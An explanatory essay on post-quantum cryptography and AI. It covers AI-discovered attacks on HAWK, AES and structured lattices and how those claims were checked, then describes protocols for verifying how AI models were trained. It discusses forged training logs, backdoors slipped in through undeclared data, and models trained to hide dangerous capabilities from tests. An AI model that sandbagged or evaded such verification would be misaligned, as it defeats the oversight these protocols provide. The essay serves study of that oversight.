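A new algorithm protects only the messages sent after the switch. Attackers can record encrypted traffic today and wait for a way to read it. If an agency sends a file in 2034 that must stay secret for 25 years, the algorithm it uses that day has to remain secure until 2059, even if the agency replaces it in 2035.

Replacing signatures is less urgent than replacing encryption, because an attacker can't use a forged signature to impersonate a website in a connection that has already ended. But many devices check software updates against a public key stored in memory that nobody can change. If an attacker learns to forge those signatures, the devices will accept malicious updates, and their maker may have to replace the hardware. A cautious maker can use hash-based signatures to sign updates.

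Migrations are also slow. NIST asked for post-quantum proposals in 2016, and the last US deadline for migrating is 19 years later. Cloudflare says hybrid encryption for IPsec, which companies use to link their offices, arrived four years later than for TLS, partly because the IPsec market relies on specialised hardware. Even an agile product can't switch to a new algorithm until the systems it connects to support it.

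### Old proofs about past facts

When a proof is about a past event, a late break casts doubt on a claim that the verifier may already have acted on. Suppose a company proves in 2027 that it trained an AI model only on an agreed set of data, and a verifier accepts the proof. In 2032 someone finds an attack on the proof system's soundness, the property that a prover cannot convince a verifier of a false claim. The verifier can demand a better system for future claims, but the 2027 proof may have been a forgery.

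How much trust survives depends on who could have known the attack in 2027. Say the verifier thought there was a 20% chance that the claim was false before seeing the proof, and now thinks there is a 10% chance that a dishonest company would have known the attack back then. If an honest company always supplies a proof and a dishonest one does so only when it can forge one, the chance that the claim is false is

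(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 2.4%

This calculation depends on reliable evidence that the proof existed in 2027. If the company could have produced it after the attack became public, the proof provides no evidence and the chance goes back to 20%. Archivists of signed documents deal with a similar problem by adding a timestamp under a newer algorithm before the old one fails. The company could also prove the claim again with a new system, but only if it has kept the original records and the verifier can tell that nobody has changed them.

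Requiring two proofs from independent systems at the start limits the damage, because a cheat would have to break both. If each system has an independent 10% chance of a soundness failure, the chance that both fail is 1%. The proofs must use different hardness assumptions and software, since a mistake shared by both versions of the statement being proved would let a false claim through. They must also refer to the same records. Designers usually ensure this with a hash of the records, so a collision attack on that hash function could undermine both proofs unless each also checks a hash made with another function.

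Using two proof systems is less attractive if the proofs must also hide private data. An attacker must break both systems to prove a false claim, but only one to learn private data. With an independent 10% chance of a leak in each, the chance of at least one leak is 19%. Designers can avoid this by choosing proof systems whose secrecy does not depend on a hardness assumption. Even then, a second proof roughly doubles the prover's work, whereas adding X25519 to ML-KEM takes only 64 bytes and a little computation.

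## AI systems as cryptanalysts, and who checks their results

Hybrids and agile systems give users time to react when somebody breaks an algorithm. In 2026 AI models began to find attacks too, including one on a signature scheme that had passed two rounds of a NIST competition. The best-documented results came from Anthropic, which developed the models and is also the main source on how they found the attacks.

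### The hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK was the only lattice scheme left in NIST's competition for additional signatures. Its public key describes a simple lattice, made up of the points with whole-number coordinates, after a secret transformation has made it hard to recognise. Anyone who recovers the transformation can sign in the owner's name.

The work of attacking a lattice grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so an attacker looks for ways to reduce that number, and a symmetry can help. For example, reflecting a square grid across a diagonal moves the grid onto itself, and only the points on the diagonal stay in place. Someone who knows the reflection can search along that line instead of across the whole plane. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles showed that, similarly, an attacker who knew a symmetry of HAWK's lattice beyond the obvious ones could recover the key by finding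 a short vector in a lattice with about half as many dimensions. According to The Hacker News, they said this did not affect HAWK at the time because nobody had such a symmetry.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, found one. By Anthropic's account, several copies of the model worked together, with access to mathematical software and published papers. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, a second worked out how to use it, and they exchanged messages until both accepted the attack. The person supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice about organising the work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing fees.

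HAWK's designers had published a challenge instance, HAWK-256. The expected work to recover its key fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million, and Anthropic released code that recovers the key in a few hours.

The attack roughly halves the bits of security of HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, the two versions meant for real use. Anthropic says that keys must now be twice as large to give the same protection. HAWK-512 would then have the security intended for HAWK-256, about 64 bits instead of 128. The challenge instance lost 26 of its 64 bits, and a proportional loss would leave HAWK-512 with 76. For HAWK-1024, the same two calculations give 128 and 152 bits instead of 256. These are rough estimates, and Anthropic considers both versions still impractical to attack.

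Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, at least four weeks before publishing it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication, according to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*. They could have doubled the key size instead, but the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that HAWK's whole purpose was to be more efficient than its rivals, so larger keys would have left little reason to use it. The attack does not work on the related scheme Falcon, which relies on a different mathematical problem.

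### Faster attacks on weakened ciphers

Anthropic's second result improved the 2013 attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128. That attack stores a huge table of partial results, then computes from the other side of the cipher and looks for a match. At one stage it has to try 256 values and look up each one. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to guess among them. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but further savings make the whole attack 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures the work. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, and it still covers only seven rounds.

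The model's first attempts made no progress, and it reported that AES was too well studied to have anything easy to find. An Anthropic researcher replied that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The model then rewrote its own working instructions to search for new ideas. Over the next three days it received three more substantive messages, which mostly told it to keep going and not to switch to an easier cipher.

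Green thought the HAWK attack was far more important than the AES result, because HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard and anyone can run the code. He called the AES result a modest, theoretical improvement. Nobody can carry out 2^89 operations, so it is not clear that the speed-up would remain if someone worked out every detail.

A less publicised result concerns LEA, a cipher for small devices that is part of an ISO standard. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The safety margin stays at 46% because it depends on the number of rounds attacked, not on how much work the attack takes. Anthropic also reported a practical attack on six of Serpent's 32 rounds, and gains of less than a factor of ten against SHA-1 and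 two other algorithms. It had not yet published the details when it announced these results in July.

Anthropic worked with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on CryptanalysisBench, a collection of 191 tasks, so that others could measure such abilities. Fluri and colleagues reported the break of KINDI in the paper on this benchmark. A fixed list of tasks has an advantage over announcements like those about HAWK and AES because it counts failed attempts.

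### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices and said an unreleased Claude model had found the results. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the structured lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, published an assessment the same day.

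The lattices in question consist of k blocks, each with n dimensions. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), if k stays fixed, the running time grows roughly like

n^(c·log n) = 2^(c·(log n)²)

where c is a constant and the logarithm is to base 2. Earlier attacks take time that grows like 2^(bn), with b another constant. Doubling n doubles the exponent of the old attacks, but it adds only 1 to log n, so the exponent of the new one rises much more slowly. Cryptographers call such an algorithm asymptotically faster, meaning that it wins once n is large enough.

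How large depends on the constants. The table uses invented ones, b = 1/2 and c = 20.

| Size n of each block | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1280 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2000 |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 | 2^3380 |
| 65,536 | 2^32768 | 2^5120 |

In this example, the new attack becomes faster than the old one when n is about 6,400. At that size both need more than 2^3000 operations, so neither is practical.

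The real figures are similar in kind. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256. Using assumptions that favour the attacker, CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not break their smallest versions. (NPR reported 2^1000 as the number of quantum bits the attacker's computer would need, but the figure refers to operations.) Both standards reach higher security levels by adding blocks while keeping n at 256. The new attack's speed-up applies as n grows, and extra blocks make the attack slower.

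Cloudflare's researchers reached the same conclusion. According to Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers*, they found that at the sizes in use, the method is far slower than the best existing attacks and would need more resources than the galaxy contains. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised users of ML-KEM to do nothing for now, since they would be more likely to lose data by making a mistake while changing keys in a hurry.

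Experts still took the result seriously. One of the independent reviewers told NPR, in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that "as a theoretical matter this does come as a surprise". The attack exploits the extra symmetry of structured lattices, which the best practical attacks ignore. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improvements will matter at the sizes used in practice. Anthropic called the algorithm "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

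Anthropic said that it had found no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the extra symmetry and need larger keys. It also reported no improved attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes of either kind. The other three papers strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for their security, and wants NIST to standardise a wider range of designs even if they are less efficient. It also mentions separate work, based on a mathematical result from OpenAI, that slightly speeds up attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices.

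### Two weeks of rumours

Anthropic had sent drafts to several future members of CIRG on 16 November, and to the US government. Word spread after a workshop on lattices at MIT. On 26 November *Nature* ran a story about a possible breakthrough, according to Knodel. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day that a major theoretical result was coming but would not endanger systems in use.

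By 28 November the rumours had shifted to a fast way of factoring large numbers, which would have broken RSA. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) traces this to a blog post by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which said it had seen no evidence of an immediate threat. On 29 November Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, linked to CIRG's website in a post that had more than 1.9 million views by midday. He then explained that the group was independent and that he was not announcing anything. The papers, when they came out, did not concern RSA. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that two members of Congress had asked for a classified briefing hours before their release.

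Nadim Kobeissi, one of the cryptographers who had an advance copy, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and why people like him had been left to reassure the public. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Knodel put more of the blame on commentators who did not wait for the papers.

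Kobeissi's complaint seems fair. Once the rumours reached the newspapers, Anthropic could have said, as Aaronson did, that no deployed system was at risk, without revealing the method. The two weeks of private review were still reasonable, and Anthropic had given HAWK's designers longer.

CIRG's members serve in a personal capacity, and Mediasat noted that the group did not explain on its website how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority. CIRG could assess these papers quickly because Anthropic chose to share them, but another company could publish without consulting anyone.

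### Checking takes longer than finding

An attack that recovers keys is easy to check. Anyone can generate a new HAWK-256 key, run the program and see whether it finds the secret key. The same test works for the attack on LEA.

The AES result was much harder to check, because nobody can run the attack. Mythos Preview found it in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. At that rate, checking one such result every week would keep eight or nine people busy. Specialists would have been quicker, since Anthropic's researchers spent part of their several hundred hours learning cryptography. But specialists are scarce, and Green warns that models are much better at producing results that look real than real ones.

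People have made convincing mistakes about lattices too. On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen, of Tsinghua University, posted a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems that would have undermined much of the field, although it did not reach Kyber's parameters. The paper was 63 pages long and few people could follow it. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) called the episode a "proper scare". Eight days after Chen posted the paper, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in one step, and Chen said he could not fix it.

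In May 2026 an author named Luo claimed to break ML-KEM, Falcon, HAWK and NTRU. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* reports two experts' objections. Daniel Apon, formerly of NIST, noticed that the attack computes the same value for any two ML-KEM keys with the same public matrix, even if their secrets differ, so the value cannot reveal either secret. Thomas Espitau added that the algorithm outputs a single ring element when the problem calls for a list of them.

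Daniel Simon's claim, from the summer of 2026, has been debated for longer. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry gave a proof that his algorithm cannot work. He answered in October with a note and a revised paper, but they have not withdrawn the proof.

| Claim | What settled it, or could | Time |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 key recovery | Running the code | Hours |
| Seven-round AES | Two researchers working through the analysis | Nearly a month |
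| Chen, 2024 | An error in one step | 8 days |
| Luo, 2026 | A target that does not depend on the secret | 8 days |
| Simon, 2026 | A proof that the method cannot work | Days, though Simon still disputes it |
| Anthropic's lattice algorithm | Machine-checked proofs and expert review | Two weeks for a first assessment |

Experts refuted the wrong claims quickly because one bad step is enough to invalidate an argument, while confirming a correct argument means checking all of it. Each claim also threatened important systems, so many experts dropped other work to examine it. An unexciting claim about a minor cipher might go unchecked for years.

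The machine-checked proofs of Anthropic's main lattice claims shorten the review, but people still have to judge how much computing power the attack would need at the sizes used in practice. Ryan expected the full assessment of the lattice papers to take weeks or months. He also told the *Wall Street Journal* that such findings are hard to verify because the computers they need do not exist, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

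The people checking the results now use AI too. CIRG used it to help optimise the new attack and estimate the computing resources it needs. In July 2026 ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found a quantum algorithm for a relative of the problem that Simon had tackled. A human researcher verified and simplified the algorithm with the help of several models, and posted it in November as *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026). The paper explains that the algorithm needs far more quantum data than the known reductions can supply, so it is not an attack on standard lattice schemes. The result took four months to publish, but by then its limits had been worked out.

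### Faster attacks, or thin years before them

HAWK's record looked respectable in the spring of 2026, after about four years in public and two competition rounds. Either the AI system did years of human work in 60 hours, or people had spent much less time analyzing HAWK than its four years in public suggested.

Most of the evidence points to the second explanation. Green wrote that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics, only well-known tools applied more thoroughly. Van Gent and Pulles had already published the first half of the attack. KINDI, with its false lemma, was another scheme that few people had examined closely. The same model gained less on AES, the most studied cipher, where it improved a 13-year-old attack by a constant factor.

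The lattice algorithm fits this pattern less well. Structured lattices have been a central topic in cryptography for over a decade, and the result surprised specialists. Thoughtworks reports that AI seems to have helped connect ideas from separate areas of mathematics, which breaking SIKE also required. One theoretical result is weak evidence that models are good at this, but if they are, they could find flaws that the same specialists would have missed even with more years of work.

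Attacks by AI systems are cheap enough to become routine. At the price of the attack on HAWK, one attempt on each of the 40 signature schemes that NIST accepted in 2023 would have cost $4 million. Green thinks the timing is good because the world is still choosing its post-quantum algorithms and can drop the weak ones. He expects public-key schemes to suffer most, since they depend on a handful of mathematical problems that too few people have studied, and ciphers to hold up better because they are messier.

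A failed machine attack is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how often models find the flaws that exist. Suppose a scheme has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. A failed attack lowers that chance to about 1% if the model finds nine in ten such flaws, but only to about 9% if it finds one in ten. Testing models on schemes that people have already broken would overstate their success rate, because those attacks are probably in the models' training data.

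AI companies could help by publishing their failed attacks. Ten days before the lattice papers came out, Chris Peikert asked them to do this and to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). CIRG, which he belongs to, later asked the companies to say which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each.

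## Cryptographic protocols for verifying claims about AI training

AI companies may one day have to show regulators, customers or rival states how they trained their models. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that such claims currently rest on trust and reputation. Since 2021, researchers have proposed several protocols in which the company (the prover) backs its claims with evidence that a verifier can check.

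### What a verifier might want to know

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists properties that governments might write into an agreement. They include the total computation, the presence of dangerous material in the training data, such as code for cyberattacks, the share of training done by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and the model's scores on agreed tests. A verifier may also need to know which program ran, whether the company left out certain data, and whether a given model came from the declared run.

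A model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training usually starts from random weights and repeats one step many thousands of times:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

At each training step, the program uses a small batch of training data to compute the gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to reduce the model's error on that batch. Anyone who has the old weights, the batch and the program can repeat the step and should get nearly the same new weights. Most of the protocols depend on this ability to repeat steps.

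### Commitments

The prover must first commit to its records so that it can't change them later to suit the verifier's questions. A commitment is a short value that fixes a record without revealing it. The simplest kind is a hash of the record together with a long random number. The random number stops the verifier from guessing the record and testing the guess against the hash. The prover later opens the commitment by revealing the record and the random number. To pass off a different record, it would need to find a collision in the hash function.

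A training run has many records, so the prover usually arranges their hashes in a Merkle tree. The prover hashes them together in pairs, then does the same with the results until a single hash is left. That hash commits the prover to every record. To open one record out of a million, the prover reveals it along with 20 other hashes, one for each level of the tree.

A commitment proves that the prover has not changed a record since committing to it. The record may have been false from the start.

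### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, March 2021) proposed a way to check the training record itself. The aim was to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check work done by untrusted computers.

1. During training, the prover regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights. It also records the settings and which data it used in each step, with hashes of the data.
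2. It encrypts this log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look random. If they came from an earlier model, it asks for a log of that model's training too.
4. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and checks that the results are close to the logged ones.

Suppose the verifier picks k steps at random, and a fraction f of all the steps are false. The chance that it picks at least one false step is

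1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of false steps | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Spot checks are good at exposing a company that invented many steps in its training log, but poor at finding a few false ones. If 1,000 steps in a run of 100,000 are false, a verifier who repeats a random 0.3% of the steps has a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only ten are false, the verifier must repeat more than a quarter of the run to have the same chance.

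The formula assumes that the prover commits to the whole log before learning which steps the verifier will check, and that repeating a false step always exposes it. If repeating a false step exposed it only half the time, 299 checks would have a 78% chance, instead of 95%, of catching a log in which 1% of the steps are false. Jia and colleagues expected fakes to show up in the largest weight changes, so they had the verifier check those instead of random steps, and the formula does not apply to their version.

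### Why rounding hides small changes

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs, the processors used for most AI training, add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order varies between GPU types. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) repeated the same training on three types of GPU and got three different models, even with the same software and random seed.

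An honest log will therefore rarely match the verifier's calculation exactly. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a log as valid if each checkpoint is within a tolerance ε of the recomputed one, but a small false step can also stay within ε. In a batch of 500 texts, each contributes about 0.2% of the gradient on average. If honest results differ by 1% of the update, the verifier can't tell whether the prover replaced one of the texts. A smaller ε would catch more false steps but would also reject honest provers. Jia and colleagues suggested setting the tolerance at the average of a few gradient updates, which leaves a lot of room for false steps.

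### The attack record

Jia and colleagues claimed that forging a proof-of-learning would take at least as much work as training the model. Five months later, in August 2021, other researchers reported forging proofs that the verifier accepted, with less work than honest training. In 2022, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, co-written by several of the scheme's designers, reported more successful forgeries. According to Choi and colleagues, researchers also forged logs that year to support false claims about the data used to train small neural networks.

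The original security argument was mainly about how hard it is to run training backwards from the final weights, and it did not cover every way of forging a log.

### Proof-of-training-data

In 2023, Choi and colleagues addressed a harder problem, in which the prover did train the model but may use more computation than the original training did to hide which data it used. They added two defences to the log and the spot checks.

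The first defence limits the prover's control over the random starting weights and the order of the data. The prover hashes each item of data, then hashes the results together with a 32-bit number it chooses, which allows repeated experiments. The final hash determines both the weights and the order. Changing a single bit in the dataset produces an unrelated order, so a prover can't choose the order first and then design data to fit it.

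The second defence relies on the way models memorise. A model does unusually well on a text it has just been trained on, and then gradually forgets it. For each text, the verifier calculates

memorisation = average error on unseen texts − error on this text

In a genuine log, this value peaks, on average, at the first checkpoint after the model saw the text. The verifier can check for this pattern using 1% of the data, without repeating any training. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% of the original training computation, not including any repetition of suspicious sections.

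They trained a version of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of words), and also tested public models with up to a billion parameters. The memorisation pattern was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, their GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 operations. Shavit gives 3.14 × 10^23 for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, about 50,000 times as much. Frontier models have since become far larger.

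Choi and colleagues say their tests are "not provably robust". The tests can miss small additions of undeclared data, which could be enough to plant a backdoor in the model. The seed defence also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated only during training. This is a serious gap because AI companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

The verifier also has to see the data, the weights and the code, which few companies would show to a rival state. Shavit suggests running the checks on a neutral computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The prover would give the verifier only hashes of its records, then load the records into the cluster, which would report whether they matched the hashes and passed the tests.

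### Repeating the training exactly

Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove the rounding differences between GPUs instead of tolerating them. The trainer calculates with more digits than the final model needs and rounds the result after each layer of the network. This removes nearly all the differences, except when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and an auditor who repeats the training rounds them the same way.

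The auditor repeats the whole run and compares Merkle trees with the trainer. If the final hashes differ, the two sides search for the first checkpoint on which they disagree, halving the range each time. With 1,000 checkpoints this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the disputed section to see who is right.

The method produced identical models on all three types of GPU, both for an image network with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The rounding log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, less than a hundredth of the space needed to save the weights at every step. The auditor used fewer than one in ten million of the logged choices, so the log could perhaps be much smaller.

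At frontier scale, repeating a full training run would be extremely expensive. Choi and colleagues had already objected that a government checking every run this way would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Companies also train large models with low-precision numbers to save time, and using extra digits would lose some of that saving. Srivastava and colleagues have not yet adapted the method to training spread over many machines, as all frontier training is. They also leave open how much a dishonest trainer could gain by manipulating the rounding log.

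The idea may be most useful when combined with spot checks. A verifier could repeat only a random sample of training steps and require exact matches, which would remove the need for the tolerance that made proof-of-learning so hard to secure.

### A fingerprint for every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents the most practical recent design. Its software records every update in a chain in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one. Hashing all the weights every time would be slow, so the software projects them onto fixed random directions and hashes the much smaller set of numbers that results. A cheater then has to alter many weights at once to keep the hash unchanged, which makes the change easier to detect. The software also repeats randomly chosen updates to check that they follow the declared training rule.

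Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to two billion parameters. For a two-billion-parameter model, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. A verifier can ask whether a particular piece of data was in the training set.

Part of the recording software runs on the trainer's own machines, and the low overhead depends on the further assumption that the trainer can't forge its behaviour or copy its code. Liu and Sharma protect it with white-box cryptography, which tries to hide keys inside a program that the attacker can read. The technique has a poor record. Stanley Chow and colleagues introduced it with a version of AES in 2002, and other researchers extracted the key in 2004. White-box cryptography may deter someone from cheating on a research leaderboard, which is what Liu and Sharma built the system for, but a state has the resources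 for a determined attack. They also describe a version that replaces the white-box component with a zkVM, which would be slower.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier repeats no training and sees neither the data nor the weights. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, built a system called Kaizen that works as follows:

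1. The prover commits to the dataset and the starting weights.
2. After each step, it commits to the new weights and proves that they follow from the old ones by the declared training rule.
3. Each new proof also shows that the previous proof was valid, so a single proof covers the whole run.

The final proof is 1.63 megabytes and the verifier can check it in 130 milliseconds, however many steps the training had. The prover does much more work, taking 15 minutes to prove each step for an image network with ten million parameters, trained on 16 images at a time. Srivastava and colleagues trained and audited a step of a similar network in six seconds with their own method.

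At 15 minutes per step, proving 100,000 training steps of a ten-million-parameter model would take almost three years. A trillion-parameter model is 100,000 times larger, so if proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a single step would take just as long. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that proves an update of ten million parameters in less than a second. By the same scaling, each step of the trillion-parameter model would take up to 28 hours, and 100,000 steps would take up to about 300 years. Large models also process far more data in each step. The prover could divide the work among many machines, but would have to pay for them.

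Training is harder to prove than inference, the use of a finished model, because it takes much longer, involves randomness, and makes each step depend on the one before, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Some researchers have therefore worked on simpler models. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) prove that the finished model is close to the best possible one for its data, instead of proving each training step. This works when the training problem is convex, meaning that any locally best solution is also the best overall, but training a large neural network is not a convex problem.

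Rounding is also a problem here because most proof systems calculate exactly with whole numbers. The prover must either train in an unusual way or prove something about a converted copy. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) is part of a recent effort to design proofs that allow for approximate calculations.

### Proving what a model does instead

In October 2026 Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, called it impractical to prove every step for a large language model with current techniques. Their system proves how well the finished model performs:

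1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which scores are acceptable.
2. The company commits to the model's weights.
3. Only then does the auditor reveal the test texts, so the company can't train the model on them.
4. The company proves the model's score without revealing the weights.

Proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor checked them in less than half a second. These figures are for 512-token texts and cover only the main operations, which Liang and colleagues timed separately. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with weights rounded to whole numbers.

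The system scales better than Kaizen because it proves much less. It does not show how much computation the company used or which data it trained on. An unusually good score on a particular text suggests that the model saw that text in training, but an ordinary score does not prove that the model didn't. A low score on a test of a dangerous skill is also weak evidence that the model lacks it, because a company can train a model to hide what it can do.

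### What each design rests on

| Design | Largest model tested | Reported cost | Main assumption beyond standard cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated sections | Nobody can fake the memorisation pattern or find a second valid log |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million | Trainer 1.2–1.4 times as long, plus a full repetition | At least one auditor is honest |
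| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | The trainer can't forge the recording software |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | 10 million | 15 minutes per step | The proof system is sound |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds per test, main operations only | The proof system is sound |

All these designs use hash functions or other commitments, which are their best-tested part. If the prover uses SHA-256, a verifier can be confident that a record matches its commitment. Zero-knowledge proofs depend on more than commitments, and they have been tested for less time. Kaizen uses a GKR-style proof, the type involved in the 2025 Fiat–Shamir attack. A single missing constraint in its software could also let a false claim through. But cryptographers can at least state what such a proof assumes and try to break each assumption separately.

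The logging schemes also depend on assumptions about training itself, including that nobody can find a second, false history that leads to the same weights. Shavit calls this plausible, and Choi and colleagues give reasons why it may be hard, but neither derives it from a problem that others have spent years attacking. This assumption has no equivalent of factoring or lattice problems, where researchers agree on what an attacker has to solve and can measure their progress.

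Shavit defines a stronger security claim, in which a verifier can check a log in time J, but no method that takes less than time F can produce a false log with a good chance of passing. F is the kind of estimate cryptographers make when they say that an attack on AES-128 takes about 2^126 operations. Shavit left open the problem of finding a provably secure and efficient protocol, and none of the later logging schemes gives a well-tested value of F for frontier training.

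### Training that nobody declares

Even a perfect proof covers only the run that the company declares. The company could train a second model on other computers without declaring it. Cryptography alone can't rule this out, so Shavit proposed monitoring the chips.

In this scheme, each AI chip saves a hash of the weights in its memory at random times, about every ten days. The owner must keep a training log to account for every hash. Governments track the chips from the factory, and inspectors visit a random sample to read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.

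The formula for spot checks also gives the number of inspections needed, with chips in place of training steps. Suppose a company owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and secretly uses 314 of them (0.3%) for a year, enough for a training run of about 10^25 operations. Allowing for some of the 314 that happened to save no hash, inspectors would have to examine 771 chips a year to have a 90% chance of finding one that took part. They would need to examine only 60 for a run about 13 times as large, but about 24,300 for a much smaller run the size of GPT-3.

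Shavit also estimated that detecting a training run of 10^25 operations anywhere in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. That would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. With more or faster chips, detecting a run of the same size would take more inspections.

The inspectors would still need a reliable way to check the logs, which proof-of-learning failed to provide. Many existing chips also lack the necessary security features, and governments may not know where they are. Some chips do other work, such as climate modelling, that nobody can easily tell apart from AI training. Shavit would therefore let owners exempt some chips, but the guarantee would not cover those chips.

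Small training runs would also escape detection. Someone could copy the weights of a properly declared model and train it further on a few ordinary GPUs. A company could also declare one model and serve its customers another. To detect that, a verifier would need separate proofs that the declared model had produced the answers.

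## How protocols for verifying AI training could be tested in public

A competition only works if capable people try to break the entries, and very few have tried to break protocols for verifying AI training. Nobody publishes statistics on such attempts, so the table uses rough counts of papers. The AES row includes every paper presented at NIST's two conferences on the candidates, even those about speed. The other rows include only well-known papers that improve an attack or study how to mount one, so their counts are minimums.

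| Target | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 AES candidates | 1998–2000 | 65, plus 192 sets of comments |
| Lattice schemes | 2018–early 2026 | At least 9 |
| The extra points in SIDH and SIKE | 2011–June 2022 | At least 4, by ten people |
| Proof-of-learning | 2021–2022 | 3 |
| Later training-verification protocols | Since 2023 | None well known |

The lattice figure is much too low, because it counts only one improvement a year up to 2023. The proof-of-learning figure overstates the outside effort, because several of the scheme's designers co-wrote one of the three papers.

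*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) listed the open technical problems in this field and found that most were getting little or no work. Several of the computer-security experts interviewed for the paper said the threat was unlike the ones they usually study. Security engineers can normally trust at least one of the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user, but here a government could order all four to work together against the verifier.

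There are probably other reasons. Nobody relies on these protocols yet, so breaking one protects no users and earns little recognition from colleagues. An attacker also needs to know both cryptography and machine learning. A cryptographer may not know how much two honest training runs can differ, and a machine-learning researcher may overlook a badly used hash function.

### What the Poseidon bounties bought

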